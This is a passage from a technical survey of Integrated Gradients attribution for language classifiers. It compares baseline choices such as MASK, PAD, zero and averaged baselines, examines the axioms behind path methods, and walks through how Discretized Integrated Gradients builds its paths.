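Enguehard (2023) prefers MASK in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, which introduces a method that moves one word at a time. He argues that PAD's embedding was never trained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. The path from PAD to a nearby word would then be short for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. MASK learned to stand in for random words, so it should ideally be about equally close to all words. In his tests, IG also scored much better from MASK than from PAD.

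*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) also recommends MASK, but suggests that PAD does badly because training *did* change its embedding. The two explanations can't both hold for the same model. Enguehard also writes PAD's embedding as a row of zeros, which would make the PAD and zero baselines identical. They weren't identical in the BERT models that Bastings and colleagues trained. When a single planted token decided the label of short film-review sentences, IG on the logit found that token 79 per cent of the time with the PAD baseline and 29 per cent with the zero baseline. Printing PAD's row of the embedding matrix settles the question for a particular model.

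MASK is a trained token, so it means something to the model, which Enguehard acknowledges goes against the idea of an uninformative baseline. His reply about distances doesn't fully answer this objection. BERT is trained to guess hidden words from their context, which doesn't require the MASK embedding to be equally far from all words. Even if it were, MASK would still lead the model to use the neighbouring words. If MASK replaces "witty" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", BERT can probably fill the gap with another word of praise. MASK then represents the best guess from context, and "witty" may get little attribution because it agrees with that guess.

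This affects methods that mask one word at a time more than it affects IG, which starts with every word masked and so provides no context for predicting the missing words. But a text made entirely of MASK tokens is far outside BERT's general training data, even though the token itself appears there, because that training masks only about 15 per cent of tokens. Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions, don't have this gap. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the standard training, which masks each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1, so the training data ranges from complete texts to fully masked ones. Most other text generators have no MASK token.

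Bastings and colleagues note that fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a general model to one task, normally uses no MASK tokens when the task is classification. It does use UNK, which replaces unknown words and words that the training procedure drops at random. They suggest this may be why LIME did better on BERT with UNK as its filler. With 3,000 altered copies per text, LIME's precision averaged 0.83 with UNK and 0.78 with MASK over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

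They tried UNK as an IG baseline only on the LSTM. With the logit as $F$, average precision was 0.84 from UNK, 0.88 from zero and 0.82 from PAD, but the results varied widely between datasets. On the shortcut that needs a second token as context, UNK scored 0.87 and zero 0.72 on short film reviews, while UNK scored 0.71 and zero 0.95 on toxic comments. UNK also carries information, because unknown words in real text are often names, misspellings or slang, and a toxicity classifier may well have learned something from that.

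### A mean embedding is not an average over baselines

The mean embedding is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. Unless the user weights them by frequency, a rare word-piece counts as much as "the". The mean probably doesn't correspond to any word.

Averaging over baselines means running the attribution from many reference texts and averaging the scores. Lundstrom and colleagues define this for a random baseline $X'$ drawn from a distribution $D$:

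$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X')\big], \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}\big[F(X')\big].$$

The second equation is this method's version of completeness. It follows from ordinary completeness, which holds for each baseline separately, by averaging both sides.

Averaging IG scores over several baselines can give a different result from averaging the baselines first. Take the function $F = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. IG gives each variable a score of 1/2 from the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 0 from $(-1, -1)$, so the average score is 1/4 each. These averages add up to 1/2, which is the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 1/2. Averaging the baselines instead gives $(-0.5, -0.5)$, from which each variable scores 0.375, for a sum of 0.75. The sums differ because the output at an average input generally differs from the average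 output.

Averaging over baselines also addresses a problem with using only one. IG multiplies by the distance $x_i - x'_i$, so a coordinate that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution even if the model relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a photo of a blackbird with a black baseline, where the bird's black pixels get zero attribution. When the baselines are many different texts, a word will rarely match all of them.

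For a classifier, drawing the baselines from the training data also makes the average baseline output equal to the model's average prediction on that data, which is a natural meaning for "before reading this text". But real texts differ in length, so the user has to cut or pad each one to match the input, and the path then joins words that happen to share a position. With 20 baselines and 50 steps each, one explanation takes 1,000 gradient computations. Drawing a new random baseline and a random point on its path for every gradient estimates the same average with fewer computations, but the scores become noisier. Averaging can also hide differences between baselines, since a word that scores +0.3 against negative reviews and −0.3 against positive ones may end up near zero.

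### A contrasting sentence

When the question compares two texts, such as why a classifier accepts one job application and rejects a nearly identical one, the second text is the right baseline. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend this use for images. They allow any baseline the user finds relevant, including another real picture, provided the user reads the scores as explaining the difference between the two outputs.

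Words that the input and baseline share at the same positions get exactly zero attribution, even if they affect the score. Suppose the input is "not good" and the baseline is "not bad". All the credit for the change goes to "good", with a negative sign if the score is for the positive class. "Not" gets zero because it is the same in both, although it is the reason "good" lowers the score.

The model's outputs for the input and the baseline also have to differ enough to be worth explaining. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a paraphrase among possible references for a sentence. If the model gives nearly the same output for both, there is little difference to attribute, and the scores mainly show large positive and negative effects of the rewording cancelling out. That may help show how wording affects a model, but it won't explain why the model rated the sentence highly.

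### Should the output at the baseline be near zero?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. By completeness, the scores then add up to roughly the output $F(x)$, so the user can read them as explaining the input alone.

They also explain why this check isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered picture would pass the check as a baseline for explaining "elephant", but the attributions could then reflect the microscope. They therefore also ask that the baseline contain no signal.

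Sinha Roy and Kundu applied the near-zero test to text by recording a model's output on inputs made entirely of one token:

| Input made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only MASK | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| only PAD | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They count this in favour of MASK, which clearly does better on this test from 25 tokens upwards. At one token both baselines fail by about the same amount, and at ten tokens MASK is still at 0.48. A baseline that passes on film reviews may therefore fail on search queries or very short tweets.

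It is less clear what the user can conclude from a pass. Several of these outputs exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities and are presumably logits. Raw logits contain an arbitrary constant, so a logit of zero has no special meaning. Suppose a two-class model gives the baseline a logit of 0.07 for the positive class and −3 for the negative class. It then assigns the positive class a probability of 96 per cent. If both logits were 1.12, the baseline would look worse, but the probability would be exactly 50 per cent. Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures show that the output depends on the token and the length, but they don't show that the all-MASK text is neutral.

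Using probabilities creates a different problem in a two-class model, since the two must add up to 1. If the baseline's probability of being positive is 0.02, its probability of being negative is 0.98, so it passes the test for positive texts but fails it badly for negative ones. For a negative review with a probability of 0.99, the word attributions must then add up to only 0.01, and a small integration error can be larger than the attributions themselves. The test doesn't work for log-probabilities, because a log-probability of zero means certainty.

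The rule worked better for the image classifiers for which it became popular. With 1,000 classes, an undecided model gives each class a probability of about 0.001, which is already near zero. Cui and Fan think the rule is wrong and that the softmax hides the flaw by pushing most class probabilities towards zero. Their counterexample is DETR, an object detector that also outputs the coordinates of a box around each object. Given a completely black image, it still outputs boxes, whose coordinates need not be zero. Cui and Fan choose the baseline based only on the input and explain whatever difference in output results.

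Following earlier work, *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead defines a neutral output as the maximum-entropy prediction, which gives each of $C$ classes the probability $1/C$. Its image method moves the input until the predictions approach this target, so it doesn't need a fixed baseline image. The same definition can be used to check a text baseline. In a two-class model, the baseline should give each class a probability of 0.5, which is equivalent to a *difference* of zero between the two logits. Using the difference avoids the arbitrary constant and treats both classes alike.

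But equal probabilities aren't always the right target. In the toxicity data that Bastings and colleagues used, 9 per cent of the comments were toxic, so a sensible model given no information about a comment would put its probability of being toxic near 9 per cent rather than 50. Martino and Tschiatschek allow other targets where they suit the domain. A neutral output also doesn't guarantee an empty input. A review that praises the acting and condemns the script might get 0.5 even though it contains a lot of information.

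Cui and Fan seem right that a nonzero baseline output doesn't make an attribution invalid, since completeness still holds. The baseline output is a poor basis for ranking baselines, but it is worth knowing because it shows how much there is to explain and whether the baseline already favours a class.

### Four baselines on one RoBERTa model

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of baselines. It studies BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning an orientation towards goals and the capacity to pursue them. The score can be positive or negative, so zero has a meaning, and the near-zero test makes more sense here than for a class logit.

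They ran IG with 300 steps on 4,735 texts from four sources: tweets about COVID-19, sentences from film reviews, sentences from women's stories about verbal aggression, and very short tweets. The four baselines were zero vectors, MASK, PAD and the mean of RoBERTa's input embeddings. To measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they ranked words by the absolute value of their scores.

The baseline made little difference overall, but MASK was consistently the worst. It had the lowest comprehensiveness on all four sources and the worst sufficiency when only a small share of the words remained, and the difference was statistically significant. The other three baselines performed about the same. But MASK had the smallest gap between the summed scores and the true change in output, with zero close behind, so an inaccurate integral can't explain its poor results.

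The model's output at the MASK baseline hardly varied with text length, but the output for zero vectors was closer to zero at every length. The outputs for PAD and the mean peaked on short texts and levelled off at high values on long ones. They were closer to zero than the output for zero vectors only between 10 and 20 tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector based on all these results.

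This contradicts the case for MASK, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the result comes from one model with one unusual output and the differences in faithfulness were small. The choice of filler also matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, even for linear models, it changes which attribution methods get the best possible deletion score, and that IG is among them when the filler is zero. Aghababaei and colleagues describe their test both as removing words and as masking them, so they may have used MASK as the filler. If they did, the MASK baseline did worse on a test that should have favoured it, which would make the result more convincing.

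On the planted tokens, by contrast, MASK beat zero for BERT when $F$ was the logit, but not when it was the probability. The ranking of baselines seems to depend on the model and on $F$, so a result from one classifier is weak evidence about another. PAD has the least support, because its output was far from zero on long texts in both sets of measurements and its results on the planted tokens were erratic.

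### Setting up the baseline in practice

The baseline should replace only the words of the text. BERT-type models put a CLS token at the start, whose final vector usually feeds the classifier, and SEP tokens at the end of each segment. Replacing these tokens would mix the effect of breaking the input format with the effect of removing the words. Aghababaei and colleagues keep CLS, SEP and any padding unchanged in the baseline, so these positions score exactly zero and the words' scores add up to the whole difference in model output between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues did the same with the start and end markers in their translation system. The baseline should also keep the position vectors, and the attention mask should be the same at both ends of the path.

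Before computing any attributions, it helps to run the model once on the baseline and check the probabilities of all the classes. The baseline should have the same number of tokens as the text to be explained, since the output can change a great deal with length. For a two-class model, probabilities near 0.5 or near each class's share of the data are a good sign. If the model already strongly favours the class it predicts for the text when given the baseline, little difference in output remains to attribute to the words, and another baseline will probably give a more useful explanation.

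For a BERT-type classifier, MASK and the zero vector are both reasonable baselines, and running both only doubles the computation. If they give high scores to different words, the explanation depends on the baseline, and readers should see both sets of scores along with the model's output for each baseline. When a decision depends on the result, averaging attributions over baselines drawn from real texts is worth the extra computing time, because these are at least inputs the model has learned to process.

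## What a path must satisfy

Completeness alone doesn't determine which path to use. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for further conditions because they could think of no test that separated the effects of unnatural inputs, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method. They listed axioms and argued that these lead first to path methods and then to the straight line. Later authors found gaps in both steps of this argument.

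### The axioms

We write $A_i(x, x', F)$ for the score of coordinate $i$ when the method explains $F$ at input $x$ from baseline $x'$. A path is monotone if no coordinate reverses direction along it.

| Axiom | In plain words | In symbols | Which paths satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If $F(z) = G(z)$ for all $z$, then $A_i(x,x',F) = A_i(x,x',G)$ | All |
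| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A coordinate that never affects the output scores zero | If $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i = 0$ | All |
| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores | $A_i(x,x',aF+bG) = aA_i(x,x',F) + bA_i(x,x',G)$ | All that don't depend on the model |
| Completeness | Scores add up to the change in output | $\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$ | All |
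| Sensitivity (a) | If one coordinate alone differs and the output changes, that coordinate gets some credit | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i \neq 0$ | Monotone paths |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable coordinates with equal values get equal scores | If swapping $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i = A_j$ | The straight line and some others |

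The first three follow from the path formula. A path score depends on the model only through its gradients, and two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, so they get the same scores. If $F$ ignores a coordinate, the slope in that direction is zero all along the path, so the coordinate's score is zero. Linearity holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives.

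Because IG is linear, subtracting the scores for two logits, computed from the same baseline, explains the difference between the logits without running the model again. Logit scores can't be combined this way to explain probabilities, which are not linear in the logits. Linearity also requires the same path for both outputs, so a method that adapts its path to the model's gradients generally loses linearity.

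Completeness needs a stronger condition than the 2017 paper gives. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) require a limit on how fast $F$ can change and require $F$ to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. They point out that being continuous and differentiable almost everywhere in the input space isn't enough. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the second requirement on the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, because its partial derivatives don't exist at any point there. Software would still return numbers on this path, using some convention for kinks. BERT's usual activation function is smooth, so this problem mostly concerns ReLU networks.

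### Symmetry doesn't force a straight line

Lerma and Lucas show that IG is not the only path method that preserves symmetry, contrary to the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues. They prove that if two coordinates start at the same value as each other and end at the same value as each other on a strictly monotone path, they get equal scores under every symmetric $F$ exactly when they stay equal along the whole path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which proposes a bent path for images, proves the easier half of this result. If the two coordinates start or end at different values, the symmetry axiom places no constraint on them, so the path can bend.

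Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simple example for inputs between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

This path is the straight diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, but from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$ it is $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$, so $x_2$ changes mostly early. Both this method and IG satisfy symmetry, but for $F = x_1x_2$ the curved path gives $x_1$ a score of 0.4 and $x_2$ a score of 0.1, while IG gives each 0.25.

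Lerma and Lucas had offered a different formula earlier and described its paths as monotone, but some are not. On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $x_1$ falls below zero before it rises. The newer formula avoids this problem, so the objection still holds. Lerma and Lucas still think replacing straight lines needs some justification.

For text, symmetry mostly means that two copies of the same word should move in step, since they have the same baseline and final embeddings. A bent path can satisfy this, but not one that moves the first copy all the way before the second starts. In the earlier example $F = x_1x_2$, moving the inputs one at a time gave all the credit to whichever moved last.

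Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) can also break symmetry between single coordinates of different words, but Enguehard's counterexample to its symmetry doesn't show this. SIG takes one word at a time and moves it from MASK to its real value while the other words keep theirs. The counterexample is a model with $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$ that reads the same word $w$ twice. The coordinate scores of either copy add up to $F(w,w) - F(\text{MASK}, w)$, so the two copies get equal totals.

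Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger symmetry axiom and found that it, too, allows other paths. What does work is to add affine scale invariance, which means that a change of units shouldn't change the scores. If someone converts a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adapts the model to match, every score should stay the same. In symbols, let $T$ stretch and shift one coordinate. Then

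$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x), T(x'), F \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

Among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both this property and symmetry. Suppose every coordinate that differs between the endpoints is rescaled to start at 0 and end at 1. Because these coordinates now have the same endpoints, symmetry requires them to stay equal along the path, so the path is the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from $x'$ to $x$.

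Requiring attributions to stay the same when the input, baseline and model are rescaled together forces every path to have the same shape, whatever the words are. This condition seems harmless for embeddings, whose coordinates have no natural units, but it takes no account of the vocabulary, so it rules out paths that bend towards nearby real words.

### The sum doesn't need a monotone path

Sanyal and Ren require monotone paths, and DIG adjusts each anchor word to keep its path monotone. With points $x^1, x^2, \dots$ along the path, they approximate the score by

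$$\sum_{k} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big).$$

They call monotonicity essential because this is a Riemann sum, which "requires monotonic paths". The argument has some basis, since they integrate over the coordinate $x_i$ itself, from its baseline value to its input value. An ordinary Riemann sum over $x_i$ needs its grid points in order, so $x_i$ can't reverse direction along the path.

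Enguehard replies that the integral can run over the path's parameter $t$ instead. This makes it a Riemann–Stieltjes integral, which weights a function by the changes in a second function. Choose $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_n = 1$ and a point $c_k$ in each interval. Then

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,d\gamma_i(t) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(c_k)\big)\,\big[\gamma_i(t_{k+1}) - \gamma_i(t_k)\big].$$

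The parameter $t$ must increase along the path, but the coordinate $\gamma_i$ can decrease, which makes the bracket negative and reverses the sign of the gradient's contribution to the sum. If the gradient is continuous and the path is piecewise smooth, the sum approaches the integral as the steps shrink. When $c_k$ is at the start of each interval, this is the sum DIG uses.

A simple check uses $f(x) = x^2$, where going from 0 to 1 should give a score of 1. We can compare a direct path with one that overshoots to 1.5 and comes back, taking the slope at the start of each step.

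| Step size | Direct path, 0 to 1 | Path from 0 to 1.5 and back to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Both sums converge to 1. The detour doubles the distance travelled and, in this example, the error, so it requires extra steps but doesn't make the sum invalid. Enguehard is right, and Sanyal and Ren's reason for requiring monotone paths doesn't hold.

Without monotonicity, sensitivity (b) still holds but sensitivity (a) does not, so he slightly overstates the case when he adds that implementation invariance, completeness and sensitivity all hold.

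### What monotone paths guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues state that every path method satisfies sensitivity (a) because completeness implies it. They describe their paths as monotone but leave this condition out of the formal definition. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the implication depends on monotonicity. If a coordinate has the same value at both ends of a monotone path, it stays constant along the path, so its attribution is zero. When only one coordinate differs, completeness therefore requires that coordinate's attribution to equal the whole change in output.

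A path that turns back can break this. Take $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x_2$ differs between the two points. Now travel by way of $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$:

1. From $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$, $x_1$ moves while $x_2 = 0$. The slope in direction 1 is $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets nothing.
2. From $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, $x_2$ moves while $x_1 = 0$. The slope in direction 2 is $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets nothing.
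3. From $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, $x_1$ moves back while $x_2 = 1$, so $x_1$ gets 1.

The scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. They add up to the change in output, but all the credit goes to $x_1$, which didn't change. For text, this would undermine using a contrasting sentence as the baseline, because a word that both sentences share could receive the credit for the difference in output.

A path that turns back can also produce negative scores for a function that never falls when either input rises, such as $F = x_1x_2$ on the unit square. For example, a path that starts at $(0,0)$, goes once counterclockwise around the square, and then continues to $(1,1)$ through $(1,0)$ gives $x_1$ a score of $-1$.

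| Part of the path | Added to the score of $x_1$ | Added to the score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |

Completeness holds again, since $-1 + 2 = 1$. But $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. Lerma and Lucas interpret the scores for this function as areas. On a simple curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. Each lap around the square moves one more unit of area from $x_1$ to $x_2$, so ten more laps would give −11 and 12. Lundstrom and colleagues use laps like these to show that scores can grow without limit while their sum stays at 1.

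On a monotone path, if $F$ never falls as the coordinates move towards the input, the slope and the movement of each coordinate never have opposite signs. Their product is therefore never negative, and neither is the score.

Requiring every coordinate of every word to be monotone is a sufficient safeguard for word scores, but it is stricter than necessary because users normally add up each word's coordinates. If one word's embedding changes and then returns to its earlier value while all the others stay fixed, $F$ also returns to its earlier value, so the detour adds nothing to that word's total. A detour can shift credit between words only if more than one word's embedding changes during it. A path satisfies sensitivity (a) for whole words if every word with the same embedding at both ends keeps that embedding along the whole path.

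Non-monotone paths also have legitimate uses. When someone attributes an output to neurons inside a network, a neuron's value can rise and fall even though the input moves in a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone path methods are useful.

### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues turn the guarantee about signs into an axiom. Call $F$ non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$ if it never falls along any monotone path between them. Non-decreasing positivity then requires

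$$A_i(x, x', F) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

whenever $F$ is non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$. They prove that, for models with continuous gradients, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods:

$$A(x, x', F) = \int A^{\gamma}(x, x', F)\, d\mu(\gamma).$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over monotone paths from $x'$ to $x$. It may depend on the endpoints but not on the model. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

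Every monotone path method satisfies the four axioms, and averaging preserves them, which proves one direction. The other direction relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. In that setting, nobody's demand can lower the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so Lundstrom and colleagues shift the baseline to zero and add a linear function $c \cdot y$ steep enough to make the sum $F(y) + c \cdot y$ non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets them subtract the attributions due to $c \cdot y$.

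A language model's output is almost never non-decreasing in thousands of embedding coordinates at once, so non-decreasing positivity would rarely restrict its attribution scores directly. The axiom restricts them in combination with linearity, because adding a linear function can make any model with bounded gradients non-decreasing.

In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues used Friedman's theorem without this extra axiom to claim that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. But Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths and assumes that cost shares are never negative. Attributions have to allow negative scores, since a word can lower an output. With negative scores allowed, the lap round the square is a counterexample, because it satisfies all four axioms but its −1 can't be an average of monotone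 path scores, which are never negative for this function. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the four original axioms imply that a method is some average of paths, monotone or not.

Sanyal and Ren cite the uniqueness claim to show that DIG satisfies the axioms, but they need only the converse, that path methods satisfy the axioms, which is true. Because its paths are monotone, DIG also satisfies sensitivity (a).

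### Averages other than IG

The corrected theorem still allows many methods. One is the Shapley value, which switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Each order is a monotone path. With 20 words there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so users have to sample them or find a shortcut.

The Shapley value and IG both give each input 1/2 for $x_1x_2$, but they differ on $x_1^2x_2$. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, IG gives $x_1$ a score of 2/3 and $x_2$ a score of 1/3, in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value still gives each 1/2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the split by exponents fairer. They prove that IG is the only method for smooth models that divides products this way and satisfies a continuity condition. Another of their results relies on proportionality, an axiom that requires each score to be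 proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. They admit that this axiom suits investors sharing a profit better than machine learning.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that each such result fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance. This is a fair criticism of the argument from symmetry and units, which compares only single monotone paths. It is less fair to the proportionality result, which starts from attribution methods in general and doesn't assume a path. Even so, a user who doesn't care about proportionality has no reason to accept that result's conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that there is a single best method.

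### The axioms don't mention real text

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that the uniqueness debate often mixed together: how to divide the change in output along a given path, and which path to use. They prove that, for a fixed smooth path and under some technical conditions, only the usual path integral satisfies a set of axioms much like those above. The path doesn't have to be monotone. These axioms don't determine which path to use, so for images they choose it with a separate principle based on the most efficient way to transform random noise into realistic pictures.

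None of the axioms in the table requires the points on a path to resemble the model's training inputs. This matters most for implementation invariance, which applies only when two models agree at every point of the embedding space. Two models can agree on every real text but disagree at points between the embeddings of real texts, in which case the axiom does not require their attributions to match.

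Suppose each of two inputs is 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent. The models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ then give the same output for all four possible inputs. But IG gives the two words equal scores for $x_1x_2$ and gives the first word twice the score of the second for $x_1^2x_2$. This difference comes entirely from points on IG's path that match no real input. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 first, and then $x_2$, gives the words scores of 0 and 1 for both models, because each step begins and ends at a real input.

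The axioms therefore do not imply Sanyal and Ren's requirement that path points lie near real words, and only affine scale invariance rules it out.

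## Building a path from real words

The axioms don't require a path to pass near real words, so Sanyal and Ren added that requirement. Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) bends each word's path so that the points where it takes gradients lie near the embeddings of other words in the vocabulary. Enguehard describes it as replacing a continuous straight path with a discretized one. The name is a little misleading, because computing IG also uses a finite number of points, and DIG changes where they lie. Connecting DIG's points with straight segments gives an ordinary path, and completeness holds for the integral along that path.

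### How DIG builds a path

DIG starts by listing, for every word in the vocabulary, the $K$ words with the nearest embeddings. This has to happen only once per model. It then builds the path backwards, from the real word $w$ to the baseline $w'$, for which Sanyal and Ren use PAD:

1. ANCHORSEARCH goes through the neighbour list of $w$ and picks one word as the anchor $a$.
2. MONOTONIZE turns the anchor into a path point $c$. It keeps every coordinate of $a$ that lies between $w$ and $w'$, and replaces the others with the value in $w$ moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the baseline:

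$$c_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ lies between } w'_j \text{ and } w_j,\\[2pt] w_j - \tfrac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. The anchor takes the place of $w$, and the search repeats until the path has $m$ points, counting the word and the baseline.
4. With the points in order from baseline to word, DIG multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next point and adds up the products.

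ANCHORSEARCH has two versions. GREEDY adjusts every neighbour as in step 2 and picks the one that moves the least. MAXCOUNT picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range. Both versions move all the words of a text together, as IG does, so the tenth gradient uses the tenth point of every word's path.

Sanyal and Ren's formula for the sum in step 4 has $m$ terms, but $m$ points have only $m - 1$ steps between them, so the last term would need a point beyond the real word. The Python library tint, which includes a version of DIG, repeats the last point, which makes the last step zero. Its sum therefore includes the gradient at the baseline but not the gradient at the real text. The IG sum given earlier does the opposite. The difference hardly matters when the steps are small and even, but DIG's steps can be large.

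The search uses only the embeddings, not the surrounding text, so the path from PAD to "good" is the same in every sentence. Two copies of a word in one sentence are therefore at the same point on the path at every step, as the symmetry axiom requires.

### One step worked out

In this example, a word has the embedding $w = (1, 1, 1)$, the baseline is $(0, 0, 0)$ and $m = 10$. The neighbour list contains two words, $p = (0.8, 0.5, 1.6)$ and $q = (1.05, 1.05, 0.7)$. A coordinate is in range if it lies between 0 and 1, and the replacement value is $1 - \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.9$.

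| Candidate | Coordinates in range | Point after adjustment | Distance moved | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = (0.8, 0.5, 1.6)$ | 2 | $(0.8, 0.5, 0.9)$ | 0.70 | MAXCOUNT |
| $q = (1.05, 1.05, 0.7)$ | 1 | $(0.9, 0.9, 0.7)$ | 0.21 | GREEDY |

MAXCOUNT doesn't account for how far out of range a coordinate is, so it selects $p$ even though the third coordinate has to move by 0.7. GREEDY selects $q$, which has two coordinates out of range, but only slightly.

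The adjustment isn't the smallest one possible, although Sanyal and Ren call it optimal. Moving each stray coordinate to the nearest end of its range would turn $q$ into $(1, 1, 0.7)$, only 0.07 away. But the first two coordinates would then make no progress towards the baseline, and the path could stall. The replacement rule guarantees some progress but moves $q$ farther. The extra movement is largest when an anchor overshoots the baseline. For example, the rule moves a coordinate of −0.2 to 0.9, although the nearest allowed value is 0.

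### Which point the next step starts from

Step 3 starts the next iteration from the anchor, not the adjusted point. In Sanyal and Ren's words, "the a becomes the new w for the next iteration". Each adjusted point therefore lies between the previous anchor and the baseline, but not necessarily between the previous path point and the baseline.

The MAXCOUNT path above continues with the next anchor, $r = (0.7, 0.4, 1.3)$. If DIG carried the anchor $p$ forward, the allowed range for the third coordinate is 0 to 1.6, so DIG keeps the 1.3. If it carried the adjusted point forward, the range is 0 to 0.9, so DIG replaces 1.3 with $0.9 - 0.09 = 0.81$.

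| Passed to the next step | Next path point | Third coordinate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor $p = (0.8, 0.5, 1.6)$ | $(0.7, 0.4, 1.3)$ | 1 → 0.9 → 1.3 |
| Adjusted point $(0.8, 0.5, 0.9)$ | $(0.7, 0.4, 0.81)$ | 1 → 0.9 → 0.81 |

In the first row, the coordinate reverses and ends up further from the baseline than the real word is. GREEDY has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it passes on $q$ and the next anchor's first coordinate is out of range, the replacement value is $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$, above the 0.9 the path had already reached.

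Such a reversal doesn't invalidate the sum, but it can shift credit between words and removes the sign guarantee that a monotone path gives.

This problem is in the published description, but it isn't clear that Sanyal and Ren's experiments had it. The two algorithms in the paper's appendix leave out the update, so a programmer who followed them literally would get the same anchor $m$ times. In the README of the released code, Sanyal and Ren describe the search and the adjustment, then add only that repeating the step gives a zigzag path. They don't specify which point the repetition starts from.

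Passing on the anchor is practical because only real words have neighbour lists. A safe implementation can use both points, taking the next neighbour list from the anchor and the allowed range from the adjusted point. Each coordinate of the new point then lies between its previous value and the baseline, so it cannot reverse direction. Users of existing code can check a finished path for reversals by comparing each coordinate across successive points.

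### How close the points come to real words

Sanyal and Ren measure closeness with the word-approximation error (WAE), the average distance from the points on a word's path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary $V$:

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\min_{v \in V}\lVert w^k - v\rVert .$$

Here $w^k$ is the $k$-th point on the path of word $w$. The WAE of a sentence is the average over its words.

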